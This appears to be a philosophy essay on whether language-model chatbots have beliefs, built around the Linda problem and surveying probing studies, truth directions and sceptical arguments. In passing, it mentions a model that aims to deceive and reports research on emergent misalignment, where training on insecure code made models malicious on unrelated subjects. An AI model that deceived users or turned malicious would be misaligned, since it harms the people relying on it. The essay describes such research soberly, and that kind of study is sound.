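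He explains this with a chess player called Jones, who takes on two grandmasters at once and does brilliantly by copying each one's moves in the game against the other. Jones's play is no sign of skill because the moves are the grandmasters', and the machine's replies come from its programmers in the same way. Block grants that Martians with a very different psychology could be as intelligent as we are, so he and Schwitzgebel would agree about the alien who hates dungarees. They disagree only about whether some ways of producing the right behaviour are disqualifying.

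Language models are not literally machines of Block's type. Millière and Buckner point out that they memorise some of their training text word for word, but that their capacity to memorise is limited and they produce text that appears nowhere in the training material. Still, if many people online have called the woman in the sketch a feminist philosopher, the chatbot may be repeating them, even if it can work out other answers for itself. Two chatbots could then give the same answer about Linda equally often, one by recalling a phrase and the other by drawing a conclusion from the sketch. Block would say that the difference matters, because thought requires a certain "richness" in the processing behind an answer, though he admits he can't say exactly what that richness is.

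## The view that belief needs the right kind of internal state

Representationalists have a more definite proposal than Block's "richness". They think a belief is an internal state that stands for something and plays a particular causal role. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, describe the usual version, in which the state also carries information and has content that can be true or false. On this view, a man who tells a visitor that the shop shuts at six believes it if he has a representation with that content and that representation leads him to say so.

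A third chatbot might represent Linda as a woman whose job is unknown, but name a job anyway because its training rewarded definite replies. It would give the same answer in every fresh conversation as the chatbot that recalls a phrase and the one that draws a conclusion from the sketch. A representationalist would say that only the one that draws the conclusion believes the answer, and only if its activations then represent Linda as a feminist philosopher. Schwitzgebel could also tell the three apart, but only if they differed in what else they were disposed to do.

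### The case against dispositions

Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum, who call Schwitzgebel's account unscientific, argued in 2018 that dispositions merely describe the behaviour that beliefs ought to explain.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum begin with causation. Fragility alone doesn't break a glass, because something also has to hit it. Similarly, a disposition to act needs some mental event to set it off. A dispositionalist could reply that whatever underlies the disposition does the causing, but would then have to say what that is. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum see no hope of matching each belief to one kind of brain state. That leaves mental representations, and a dispositionalist who appeals to those has more or less accepted that belief needs the right kind of internal state.

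Another argument for this view comes from psychology. People asked to make a pile of spades and clubs work faster and make fewer mistakes than people asked to make a pile of cards that are neither diamonds nor hearts, even though the two piles are identical. A representationalist can explain the difference by saying that the second group's belief about the task contains negations, which take extra work to apply. A dispositionalist can report that the groups are disposed to sort at different speeds, but this restates the difference without explaining it.

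Another example is a 1959 experiment by Festinger and Carlsmith. Their subjects spent a long time turning knobs, then agreed to tell the next person that the task was fun. Some received $20 and others $1, and those who received $1 later said they had liked the task more. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain that $20 was a good enough excuse for a lie. The others had lied for almost nothing, which conflicted with their belief that they were good people, and they removed the conflict by coming to believe that the task had been fun. On this explanation, beliefs are states that can clash with one another and change as a result.

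Their view also bears on Audi's distinction between having a belief and being ready to form one. Someone who knows that there are eight planets will agree that there are fewer than 127. If she has stored only the first claim, she should usually take a little longer to agree to the second, because she has to infer it. Timing is an imperfect guide even for people, who may need longer to recall an old password than to draw an easy inference. It would be even less useful for a standard language model, which runs through the same layers for every token. To find out what the model had stored before we asked the question, we would have to look inside it.

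Schwitzgebel's reply to findings like these is the same as his objection to tying belief to human architecture. In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, he adds that representationalism "overcommits on cognitive architecture". One problem he raises is how to specify which representations cause a given behaviour. In a 2016 blog post, *dispositionalism vs representationalism*, he wrote that he would give up dispositionalism the day science could point to the very structure someone has if she believes that her daughter is at school.

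His reply is strong against a theory that defines belief in terms of human psychology. A chatbot presumably feels no discomfort when it contradicts itself, but that alone would be an odd reason to deny that it has beliefs. The reply is weaker against the modest claim that a believer needs *some* internal state with the right content and effects. That claim leaves open what the state is made of, and researchers can test it on a language model because they can record every number the model computes.

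### Four requirements on a belief about Linda

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four requirements that an internal state should meet before we call it belief-like. They accept that many theories of belief don't require internal representations, but they look inside models for the practical reason that behaviour is a poor guide to what a model believes. We can find out how confident a person is by offering her bets for money, but we can't pay a model. However, researchers can inspect and edit a model's activations more precisely than they can a person's brain.

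Researchers who hold this view look for a mechanism by which the model internally tags a sentence as true or false, perhaps with a degree of confidence, and then uses that tag to determine what it writes. A model can meet each requirement to a greater or lesser degree.

The first is *accuracy*. The tags should mostly be correct on subjects where we would expect the model to have true beliefs, since we credit a model with beliefs partly to explain why it does so well. Our method of reading the tags must therefore work on settled claims, such as that Paris is in France or that Linda majored in philosophy. Accuracy doesn't require that Linda be a feminist philosopher. Herrmann and Levinstein also suggest including claims that a model couldn't reasonably be sure of, such as that the Milky Way has an even number of stars. Linda's occupation is a milder case, because she is invented and the sketch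 doesn't give her job. If the method returned "certainly true" for the claim that she is a feminist philosopher, the model might be overconfident, or the method might be picking up how well a claim suits the sketch.

*Coherence* requires that the tags fit together and extend to logical combinations of sentences. If the model's state gives a credence of 0.9 to "Linda is a feminist philosopher", it should give at least 0.9 to "Linda is a philosopher", by the conjunction rule, and about 0.1 to "Linda is not a feminist philosopher". Rewording a claim without changing its meaning should not change the credence. Nobody's beliefs are perfectly coherent, as the students in Tversky and Kahneman's experiments showed, so a small violation would not disqualify the chatbot from having beliefs. But if its state gave 0.9 to the conjunction and 0.2 to "Linda is a philosopher", we would struggle to say whether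 it believed she was a philosopher.

Under *uniformity*, the model has to tag claims in the same way whatever they are about. A method that reads these tags for claims about where cities are should also read them for claims about Linda. If the method worked only on sentences about Linda, it might be detecting something peculiar to them, such as how often the words "feminist" and "philosopher" appear together. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that they include this requirement partly for our convenience. A model that tracked truth differently for each subject would still have beliefs in some sense, but it would have no single belief-like representation, and its beliefs would be hard to find.

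Finally, *use* requires the model to rely on the tag when it decides what to write. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's illustrations, a user going out in the rain asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple, and the model recommends the umbrella. Researchers then push its internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that state. Similarly, pushing the chatbot's state for "Linda is a feminist philosopher" towards falsehood should change both its answer about her job and the book it suggests for her birthday.

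Use is the hardest requirement to check, because what a belief leads a system to write also depends on its other internal states, such as its aims. A model that aimed to deceive would benefit from true beliefs as much as an honest model would, but it would write very different things.

None of these requirements concerns how long the state lasts. Herrmann and Levinstein discuss stability over time but leave it for later work. A state in the Linda case that met all four requirements would therefore be a good candidate for an occurrent belief. To call the belief dispositional, we would also need to know whether the model still had the state, or something that reliably restored it, after the conversation moved on to another subject.

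### Belief and truth

A model could represent Linda as a feminist philosopher without believing that she is one. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) question the inference from correct answers to knowledge, on which Cappelen and Dever's argument relies. We can learn what a word means from a dictionary and which animals have passed by from tracks in the snow, but neither the dictionary nor the snow knows anything.

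They then grant, for the sake of argument, that a model's states represent the world, and ask what would make any of these states a belief. Their answer is that beliefs are answerable to truth. If someone imagines that he is the head chef of a French restaurant, the fact that he isn't doesn't make his imagining defective, but if he *believes* it, his belief is defective simply because it is false, even if it makes him a more confident cook.

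Hofweber and colleagues think that this counts against beliefs in a model that has only learned to predict text. The function of its states is to help it assign the right probabilities to the next token. Such a model might well develop an accurate picture of the world, because that helps with prediction. But a simpler, false picture that predicted the text equally well would fulfill the same function.

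Chatbots go through further training, in which people rate their answers and the company adjusts the model to earn better ratings. Hofweber and colleagues argue that if the raters reward truthfulness, truth can become part of the purpose of the model's states, and some of those states can then become beliefs. They add that a company might get the same result by choosing the original training text carefully, or by connecting the model to the world in other ways.

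Whether the chatbot believes what it says about Linda would then depend partly on how it was trained. If raters generally favoured truthful answers, the state behind "feminist philosopher" may be a real belief that goes beyond the evidence. If they mainly favoured confident replies that complete a story, the state may be closer to imagining. This example is especially hard to judge because readers often imagine things about invented people, and no rater could have checked Linda's job.

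The purpose of training may not matter this much. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that people track the truth about many things even though natural selection favored reproduction, not accuracy. They are responding to the claim that a system trained to predict text can't represent truth, and Hofweber and colleagues don't make that claim. But the comparison is a problem for Hofweber and colleagues too. If human beliefs can be answerable to truth although evolution selected for something else, a model's states might be too, even without human raters.

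### How to test for the state

An experimenter could look for the belief about Linda with a *probe*, a small, separate program that learns to read a piece of information from the language model's activations.

1. Collect activations. The experimenter writes sketches of many invented people and follows each with statements that the sketch makes true or false, such as "Linda majored in philosophy" and "Linda majored in chemistry". She adds ordinary facts and falsehoods about other subjects. She runs each text through the model and records the list of numbers, h, that one layer computes for the last token. She leaves out the statement that Linda is a feminist philosopher, because nobody knows whether to label it true or false. If she labelled it true because the chatbot says so, the probe would learn to predict the chatbot's answers, and it would be no surprise when the two agreed.

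2. Train the probe. In its simplest form, the probe multiplies each number in h by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant b, and turns the total into a probability: p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)). Training adjusts the weights w until p is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. The weights pick out a direction in the space of possible activations, which researchers call a *truth direction*.

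3. Check the probe on wordings and subjects that it has never met, including negations. Only if it passes does the experimenter apply it to "Linda is a feminist philosopher". A high p would then be some evidence that the model represents the claim as true.

4. Alter the state. While the model processes the sketch and the claim, she shifts h along the truth direction towards falsehood and lets the model carry on. If the state is a belief, the chatbot should stop calling Linda a feminist philosopher, and it should also leave her out when the user asks for a list of the philosophers in a group. As a control, the experimenter should make an equally large change in a random direction, since almost any damage to a model will alter some of its answers.

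If the last step changed only the phrase "feminist philosopher" and not the related answers, the experimenter would have found a state that controls a phrase, and a representationalist would require more than that to call it a belief.

### Reading a fact that the model doesn't use

An experiment with the board game Othello shows why the last step is necessary even when a probe is accurate. Goldstein and Levinstein describe how Li and colleagues trained a language model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3". The training data included no board or rules, but the model learned to produce legal moves. The researchers then trained probes to identify from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, and the probes were wrong only 1.7 percent of the time.

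A probe's success in recovering the board from Othello-GPT's activations doesn't prove that the model keeps track of the board. The activations might contain only a record of the moves so far. A powerful enough probe could learn the rules of Othello during its own training and replay the moves to compute the board. In that case, only the probe would represent the board. Or the activations might encode the board in a form that the model never uses.

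To find out, the researchers edited the activations to correspond to a different board and checked which moves the model then predicted. The predictions changed to fit the edited board, even when the predicted moves were illegal on the real one. This is strong evidence that the model was using the representation the probes had found.

A probe for Linda's occupation could mislead us in the same way. The model's activations carry the information that Linda majored in philosophy and cared about discrimination, because both facts are in the prompt. A probe trained on similar descriptions might itself learn that such people tend to be feminist philosophers. It would then output "feminist philosopher" whether or not the model represented Linda as one.

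The Othello research also shows that a probe's results can depend on the categories researchers choose. According to Friedman and Duede, later work found that probes gave very different results when researchers described the board in terms of the two players' turns instead of black and white. The researchers had started with categories that seemed natural to them but weren't necessarily the ones the model used. Truth might be another category like this. A model could instead sort sentences by whether experts widely accept them, and researchers who tested it only on settled facts wouldn't notice the difference.

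### What probes for truth have found

The early probes tracked something other than truth. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that distinguished true from false sentences with impressive accuracy, but their sentences included no negations, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent, roughly what guessing would achieve on an even mix of true and false sentences. The probes failed even after some training on other negated sentences.

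Burns and colleagues had tried a different approach, based on coherence instead of labelled examples. They looked for a feature of the activations that behaved as truth should, giving a sentence and its negation opposite values. Herrmann and Levinstein found this method fragile as well. Other properties also behave this way, and "most Westerners believe this" does so closely enough that the method could pick it out instead of truth.

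Also in 2023, Liu and colleagues reported that a model's outputs can conflict with its internal representations of truth. If this happened in the Linda case, the chatbot would keep calling her a feminist philosopher while the probe classified the claim as false. A representationalist who trusted the probe would say the chatbot doesn't believe its own answer. But given the trouble probes have with negation, it would be reasonable to first suspect that the probe is wrong.

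Later experiments did better. Marks and Tegmark found that large models represent truth approximately along a line. Besides testing accuracy, they tested for use by asking a model whether a statement such as "Paris is in France" was true, altering the activations along the supposed truth direction, and measuring how the probabilities of "True" and "False" changed. They also found different directions for plain and negated statements about cities, which counts against uniformity. Friedman and Duede report that Bürger and colleagues explained this by finding two directions, one that tracks truth in general and another that depends on whether the sentence is negated.

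Researchers can also create such states on purpose. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) summarises work by Slocum and colleagues, who trained models further on invented facts and measured how deeply the models absorbed them. Some of the implanted facts behaved much like real knowledge, but those that contradicted basic knowledge of the world remained brittle. A company could presumably implant the claim that the Linda of the psychology problem became a philosopher, since that contradicts nothing very basic. The model's weights would then encode something about Linda herself before any user asked, and its steady answer would be much better evidence of a dispositional belief than it ordinarily is.

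Two results from 2026 make the search for a single truth tag look harder. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) separates a general truth direction from directions specific to particular domains. The researchers added each direction to the activity of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters as it handled 1,024 factual questions, then measured how far the model favoured the correct answer. Most of the domain-specific directions made the model more truthful. The general one made it less truthful, though it may still be useful for monitoring what a model represents. Herrmann and Levinstein want one state to have both uniformity and use, but in this model the direction that applied across domains did not improve the answers. If this holds more widely, a probe trained on cities and chemistry might classify the claim about Linda correctly and still miss the state that produces the chatbot's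 answer.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that the results depend heavily on which layer the researchers examine, and that early layers seem to capture surface features of the text. Explicitly asking the model to judge whether something was correct also changed the truth directions considerably, and could make the probes work better on factual questions. The instruction may therefore produce the judgment that the probe detects, rather than reveal a belief the model already had. An experimenter who wants to know what the model believes about Linda should also probe it while it does something else with the sketch, such as correcting the spelling.

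### An experiment on competing beliefs

In the experiment closest to the Linda case, reported in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) define a belief as a representation of a concept that emerges inside the model in response to a prompt. They don't use truth directions. They wanted to test one possible indicator of consciousness from a list, which is whether a system forms beliefs, acts on them and monitors them, but they don't claim that passing would make a model conscious.

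They gave two open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B, factual questions that the models could already answer, usually with a wrong answer included in the prompt. A typical prompt said that according to an encyclopedia the capital of France is New York, then asked for the capital of France. The model reasoned in writing before answering. To see which answer was active inside the model at each point, the researchers copied its internal state into a separate run of the same model, in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x", and checked whether the resulting text mentioned Paris or New York. They calculated how often each answer appeared across layers and positions, then subtracted the wrong answer's score from the right answer's. A positive result means the right answer was dominant.

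| What the prompt added to the question | Gemma (median) | Llama (median) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| A neutral mention of the wrong answer | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| The wrong answer as a plain assertion | −0.35 | 0.21 |
| The wrong answer, credited to an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| The wrong answer, credited to an encyclopedia | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| The wrong answer, with an instruction to trust the model's own knowledge | −0.01 | 0.26 |
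| The wrong answer, with an instruction to treat the user as authoritative | −0.49 | 0.12 |

Asserting the wrong answer had a much larger effect than mentioning it, so the measure doesn't just count words in the prompt. To test whether the model used such an internal state, the researchers took one that carried the answer the model hadn't chosen and added it repeatedly while the model reasoned. This moved the model's relative preference between the two answers in the intended direction between 66.7 and 85.4 percent of the time, depending on the model, the task and the answer they were strengthening. Chance would be 50 percent. A small shift towards New York counted even if the model still answered Paris.

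They also tested whether the models could monitor these states. Each model saw 30 prompts labelled 1, 2 or 3 according to how dominant an answer had been, without being told what the labels meant, and then labelled new prompts. On factual questions the models were right 42 to 54 percent of the time, against 33 percent for guessing. On a harder task about what a pronoun refers to, Llama did no better than chance. When the researchers injected the wrong answer into Gemma's internal state on the factual questions, Gemma gave that answer the highest label in 47 percent of cases, up from 17 percent. This suggests that a chatbot's remarks about its own opinions could carry some information about its internal states, though not yet much.

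A similar experiment on Linda could compare "feminist philosopher" with "bank teller". It would be harder to interpret, because the sketch already contains the word "philosophy", which might appear in the decoded text whatever the model had inferred. The researchers had similar difficulties with the pronoun task, where both possible answers appeared in the sentence.

The larger question is whether a dominant concept is a belief. When someone imagines New York as the capital of France, New York is dominant in her thinking too, but she need not believe that it is the capital. Friedman and Duede raise this sort of worry about probes. They distinguish believing a claim from *accepting* it, which means treating it as good enough to act on. During a trial, a lawyer may accept that her client is innocent, and reason and speak accordingly, without believing it. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay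 much the same across contexts, whereas what someone accepts can change with the stakes. Belief and acceptance can both guide what a system writes, and both have to be fairly coherent, so a state could meet most of Herrmann and Levinstein's requirements without being a belief.

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues' results give this worry some support. Replacing the Reddit post with the encyclopedia, which ought to matter to a believer, moved the measure by 0.18 in Gemma and 0.07 in Llama. Replacing the instruction to trust its own knowledge with the instruction to defer to the user moved it by 0.49 and 0.14, at least twice as far. The comparison isn't conclusive, because a model might treat the instruction to defer as a sign that the user is well informed. But a state that changes more in response to an instruction than to a better source looks more like acceptance than belief. The chatbot might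 likewise accept, rather than believe, that Linda is a feminist philosopher, because the user has given it a character sketch and asked it to say who she is.

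## The view that the chatbot is predicting or playing a part

Sceptics doubt that a chatbot has any opinion behind its answer about Linda, because it may only have predicted how the text was likely to continue. By contrast, a lawyer who accepts her client's innocence during a trial still has an opinion of her own. If the sceptics are right, the chatbot's answer stays the same because Tversky and Kahneman wrote the description of Linda to fit one type of woman, and a good predictor of text will continue it to match that type each time.

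### What the model has to work out

The best-known sceptical argument comes from Murray Shanahan, a professor at Imperial College London. *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan 2022) separates the "bare-bones" model, which only computes how likely each possible next token is, from the larger system that a company builds around it. When we type "The first person to walk on the Moon was" and get "Neil Armstrong", Shanahan thinks that in an important sense we have asked which words are most likely to follow ours, given how words are distributed in the vast public stock of English text, rather than asked about the Moon landing.

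He adds two more prompts. "Twinkle twinkle" gets "little star", and "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to" gets "the Shire". For a reader, the three answers relate to the truth in very different ways, because Armstrong was a real man, Frodo is a character in a novel, and the little star is barely even a fictional object. The model does the same thing in all three cases. Linda is like Frodo, because there is no real woman for the answer to be right or wrong about.

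Shanahan also argues that it is a category mistake to confuse knowing which words tend to follow others with knowing a fact. A model may assign a high probability to "Burundi" after "The country to the south of Rwanda is", but that is not the same as knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. He asks doubters whether knowing that "little" tends to follow "Twinkle, twinkle" is the same as knowing that twinkle twinkle little, which nobody could know because it doesn't state a fact.

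The nursery rhyme shows that predicting words differs from knowing facts, but not that a system that predicts words knows nothing. A geography teacher may be good at predicting what her best pupil will write next because she knows where Burundi is. Goldstein and Levinstein make this point about physics textbooks, whose next words are easier to predict for a system that represents some physics. Shanahan considers whether training produces such mechanisms, but answers that they could not in themselves be sensitive to truth, because the bare model has nothing outside its text to check its words against. Marks and Tegmark's probing experiments give some reason to doubt this answer, since they found a state in the model that separates true statements from false ones and affects what the model writes. But the model acquired that state from text too, so Shanahan could still say that nothing outside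 text has ever corrected it.

Shanahan doesn't think that further training by human raters changes much. He imagines a divisive politician called Boris Frump, about whom the model is equally likely to produce a compliment or an obscenity before this training. If raters prefer neutral replies, the trained model will call him "a well-known politician". On Shanahan's account, we are then asking which words are likely both to follow and to please users and raters. Hofweber and colleagues thought that raters who reward truthfulness could achieve more than this, but raters who like definite replies would make "feminist philosopher" more likely than "the sketch doesn't say" without making it any better supported.

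### A world that can prove the answer wrong

Shanahan's more important condition is that a system as a whole can have beliefs about the world we share only if it can revise them in the light of evidence from that world. He imagines Alice asking her friend Bob which country is south of Rwanda, then putting the same question to BOT, a simple question-answering program built on a language model. Both answer Burundi. Bob understands that Alice is asking a question and what she wants to know. If she doubts his answer, he can look at a map, ask someone better informed, or discuss it with her. BOT can do none of this. Shanahan sees no category mistake in asking whether BOT as a whole has beliefs, but he thinks it has none.

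He applies this condition to the system rather than to each belief separately, which matters because nobody can check what Linda does for a living. The students in the original experiment could still have opinions about her, because they were people who found things out and changed their minds accordingly. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that meets the condition on other subjects might believe something about Linda, even though she is invented.

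Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, explains that when he writes that a chatbot doesn't really believe something, he means that the word "belief" isn't always appropriate for the chatbot, even where it would suit a person who said the same thing. He says he never meant this as a metaphysical claim. To show where the word does fit, he gives the example of a pot on the other side of a room. A person asked whether the pot is full of water can walk over, look inside, and change what she says and does as a result, but a chatbot that only exchanges text can't do this. He allows that less caution is needed as engineers add images, then web searches and the ability to run code, then a robot body or a body in a virtual world.

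In 2022 he was more cautious about each of these steps. He warned that a system that labels a photograph "dog" might be responding to a kennel in the background, because it had learned only which words and pictures go together. He would have had fewer doubts about a system that made guesses about images, checked them, and was then trained not to repeat its mistakes. He was also cautious about SayCan, a robot that used a language model to suggest actions, such as finding a sponge, while a separate module judged which actions were possible. Its language model had learned to use words from text alone, without taking part in any shared activity.

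Many chatbots now routinely search the web, read images and run code. Suppose one writes a program, runs it, gets an error message it didn't predict, and rewrites the program. Something outside its own text has shown it to be wrong, and it has changed what it does. That is quite close to walking over to the pot, and it seems to meet Shanahan's condition for claims about files and programs. The match is weaker elsewhere, because most of what a search returns is more text, and a correction usually lasts only for the conversation since the weights stay fixed. But Shanahan treats the use of "belief" as a matter of degree, so the word can partly apply to a system that partly meets the condition.

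A chatbot with a search tool could look Linda up and find that she is a character in a psychology experiment and that the sketch gives her no job. If it then withdrew its answer, we would have a reason to say that it had believed the answer until then. If it kept repeating "feminist philosopher" whatever it found, we would have a reason to doubt that belief was involved at all.

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that a model doesn't need eyes for its states to be about the world. Cats affect the model's states indirectly, by causing people to write the text that shapes them. They add that even this causal link may not be necessary. A barometer reading represents a coming storm although neither causes the other, because a fall in pressure causes both. These are good replies to the view that a text-only system cannot represent cats. But Shanahan also wants the world to be able to correct the system,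 and a barometer that represents storms cannot detect that it was wrong about one.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) defend a more radical view in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that a model's outputs could have literal meanings only if the model had certain intentions, which it cannot plausibly have. If they are right, the chatbot has never claimed that Linda is a feminist philosopher, and users read that claim into its words. Its answer would then have no value as testimony, but this wouldn't directly show that the chatbot has no beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein compare it to someone who sounds out French sentences without knowing French. We can question whether the sentences mean anything when he says them without doubting that he has beliefs.

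### The scriptwriter

Derek Shiller of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, gives sceptics a way to explain the chatbot's answer even if the model does know things. He points out that a chatbot conversation is a script with two characters, which the program labels "user" and "assistant". The person writes the user's lines and the model writes the assistant's. Technically, they could swap characters or take turns word by word, and the model predicts the user's lines as well as the assistant's.

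Shiller therefore compares the model to a scriptwriter, or better, a script *guesser*. If a company paid you to read dialogues between users and a polite, helpful chatbot and guess each next word, you would get good at it with practice. But you would have no reason to conclude that you were the chatbot.

Suppose the sketch of Linda comes up. You have read thousands of these dialogues, and you know that the assistant usually gives a definite answer that fits the description. So you guess "Linda is a feminist philosopher", and you are right. You may think yourself that the sketch doesn't reveal her job, or that she probably works in an office. Your guess expresses a belief about the assistant, and you would make the same guess every time because you are good at guessing and the character is predictable.

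Shiller supports the comparison with an experiment in which researchers trained a model on text about an imaginary chatbot called Pangolin, which answers in German even when the question is in English. When they asked the model to continue a dialogue in which Pangolin spoke next, it wrote in German. Shiller doubts that the model had come to identify with Pangolin. If someone told you, wrongly, that you ask questions with a certain inflection, you probably wouldn't start using it, but you might tell an actor who was playing you to use it. The experiment fits his interpretation well but hardly proves it, because a model that had learned to speak as Pangolin would also have written in German.

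The comparison also offers another explanation for the chatbot's consistency later in a conversation. Shiller notes that models use a character's past lines to predict its future ones. Once the assistant has called Linda a feminist philosopher, a model that predicts well will keep describing her as one, much as a novelist keeps a character's eyes the same colour from chapter to chapter. If the chatbot still writes about her as a philosopher twenty messages later, that may show only that the model is good at keeping a text consistent.

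Shiller doesn't claim to have shown that models lack beliefs. He allows that a model might be like a method actor, who gets the lines right by thinking as the character does, but he suspects it does something stranger. One reader objected that a system could work exactly as he describes and still be a coherent persona. Shiller replied that he had meant only to point out differences from human conversation to keep in mind when assessing whether a chatbot is a person.

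### A part with nobody behind it

The scriptwriter comparison works because a scriptwriter has a life outside the script. She could tell a friend what she really thinks about Linda, and we could compare that with what she wrote. It is hard to say what the equivalent would be for a model. We can ask it to write as a cautious statistician, who says that the sketch doesn't reveal Linda's job. But the statistician is another part, and we have no obvious reason to treat his lines as the model's own opinion and the assistant's lines as pretence.

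This suggests a reply to the sceptic. Suppose a system treats Linda as a feminist philosopher whenever the matter comes up, in both its writing and its inferences, and contains no other view of her. Someone who calls this "only playing a part" then makes the same predictions as someone who calls it belief. For a dispositionalist, at least, the two have nothing left to disagree about except perhaps consciousness.

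The reply requires that the chatbot play the part without exception and that the model have no other view behind the answer. The Linda case guarantees neither, since the chatbot is consistent only in answering one question, and we don't know whether the model has another view. Researchers can study the second condition, and *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reviews relevant experiments. In one, Sturgeon and colleagues had models play historical figures and found that even when the models were convincing, their representations of truth stayed largely intact. A model writing as Charles Darwin can therefore produce Darwin's mistakes while still representing them as mistakes, which we would ordinarily call playing a part.

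A model seems to keep a separate view of what is true while playing some parts, but other parts may change that view. When researchers train a model on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure computer code, it sometimes becomes malicious on unrelated subjects too, which is called *emergent misalignment*. Sturgeon and colleagues found that this changed the model's representations of truth more broadly. Lampinen and colleagues, whom Beckmann and Butlin also cite, found that a direction encoding whether the model represents a claim as true depends on the persona the model has adopted.

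The helpful assistant is the hardest case, because companies train the model to adopt that character by default and there may be no more basic character behind it. If a reliable probe showed that the model represented Linda's job as unknown while the assistant called her a philosopher, Shiller's guesser would describe the model well. Saying that the model was only playing a part would add little if it represented the claim as true and used it.

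The software engineer Ben Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that a single prompt, such as an instruction to act as a villain, can invert a model's apparent beliefs. He thinks something so easily displaced is a context-dependent prediction, and that it isn't helpful to call it a psychological state. But a person told to act as a villain also changes what she says at once. This casts doubt on her beliefs only if nothing beneath the act stays the same, and the Darwin experiment suggests that something often stays the same in models.

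### Why instability is a problem for both sides

Goldstein and Levinstein think instability across prompts is the most serious threat to the idea that chatbots have beliefs. For them, the crucial question is whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained by goals. If a model asserts something in one conversation and denies it in the next because the user phrased the question differently, no single set of beliefs and desires explains both answers. They think models' behaviour in games suggests an ability to make the sort of plans that beliefs and desires would explain, but they do not consider the evidence decisive.

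They offer two replies to the threat. The first uses their idea that sessions are separate agents. If they are, two sessions that disagree are no more incoherent than two people who disagree. The second is that a model's words can differ from its beliefs, so its beliefs might be stable even when its statements are not.

Either reply makes the chatbot's consistency about Linda weaker evidence of belief. If sessions are separate agents, asking a thousand times means asking a thousand identical agents once each. Their agreement is some evidence that any one of them would give the same answer if asked again, but none has yet shown that it would stick to its answer. And if a model's words can differ from its beliefs, giving the same answer every time is weak evidence of a steady belief. Someone who uses either reply to excuse a chatbot's inconsistency elsewhere can't treat its consistency about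 Linda as strong evidence that it has a belief.

### Who would hold the belief

If the chatbot does believe something about Linda, it isn't clear whether the believer is the weights, the instance or the persona. The choice makes little difference for a belief such as "Paris is in France", because the information is in the weights and the assistant will give the same answer in almost any conversation. But the sketch of Linda exists only in the text of one conversation. Another user might at the same moment give the same model the same sketch and add that Linda has worked in a bank for nine years. If the believer is the model as a whole, it then believes both that Linda is a philosopher and that she is a bank teller, and it has no way to detect the conflict.

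In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers (2025) asks what we are talking to without assuming that it has real beliefs. He says a system has a *quasi-belief* that P if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes P. An interpretationist would say this is what belief is, but Chalmers uses it only to define a new term, so that people who disagree about belief can still discuss what a chatbot will do. Congdon quotes him as saying that quasi-beliefs are "cheap", since even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has some about the shape of the flat. The term differs slightly from Schwitzgebel's belief\*, which sets aside the question of consciousness, because Chalmers also sets aside whether being interpretable as a believer is enough to make something one.

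If the best interpretation of something's behaviour is that it believes Linda is a feminist philosopher, we can therefore say that it quasi-believes this, and then ask what it is. According to Beckmann and Butlin's summary, Chalmers's answer is a *virtual instance*, which is the model as it runs in one conversation, wherever the computing happens. He rejects the model itself because it is an abstract mathematical function that doesn't change during a conversation and behaves very differently across conversations. He rejects the hardware because a company may process one message in New York and the next in Texas, while each machine works on many conversations at once. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* compares a virtual instance to an online shopping cart, which is real and keeps its contents even though no single machine contains it.

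Chalmers finally prefers what he calls a *thread*, a series of instances in which each one takes over the conversation's history from the one before. Companies sometimes switch a conversation from one model to another, and the user still seems to be talking to the same thing. In the Linda case, whatever answers the second message inherits the sketch and the first answer, so it counts as the same quasi-believer.

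Goldstein and Lederman approach the problem as interpretationists. On their view, as Beckmann and Butlin describe it, we should look for the entity whose behaviour we can predict by giving it a coherent and fairly simple set of beliefs and desires, without dividing the system more finely than necessary. They think the model as a whole fails this test but instances pass it. An instance tends to want to be helpful, honest and harmless, and it also takes on goals from the prompt. The desire to be honest is some evidence for a belief about Linda, because an honest instance that calls her a feminist philosopher presumably thinks she is one. But the desire to be helpful could also explain why it names a job when the sketch doesn't give one.

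The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that nothing on the chatbot's side of a conversation lasts long enough to be a believer. In his view, only the transcript and the similarity of the weights link one step to the next, and these links are too weak to make the steps a single mind. He calls the appearance of a lasting conversation partner the "persisting interlocutor illusion".

### What lasts during a conversation

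Beckmann and Butlin reply to Birch by describing what a model stores as it processes text. For each token, every attention head (one of the many units that move information between tokens) stores two lists of numbers, a *key* that works like an index entry and a *value* that holds the information. When the model processes a later token, it matches that token against the stored keys and retrieves the relevant values. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers and, on their count, 8 sets of stored keys and values in each. With 100 earlier tokens, a single prediction therefore uses 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 separate connections, each carrying 128 numbers.

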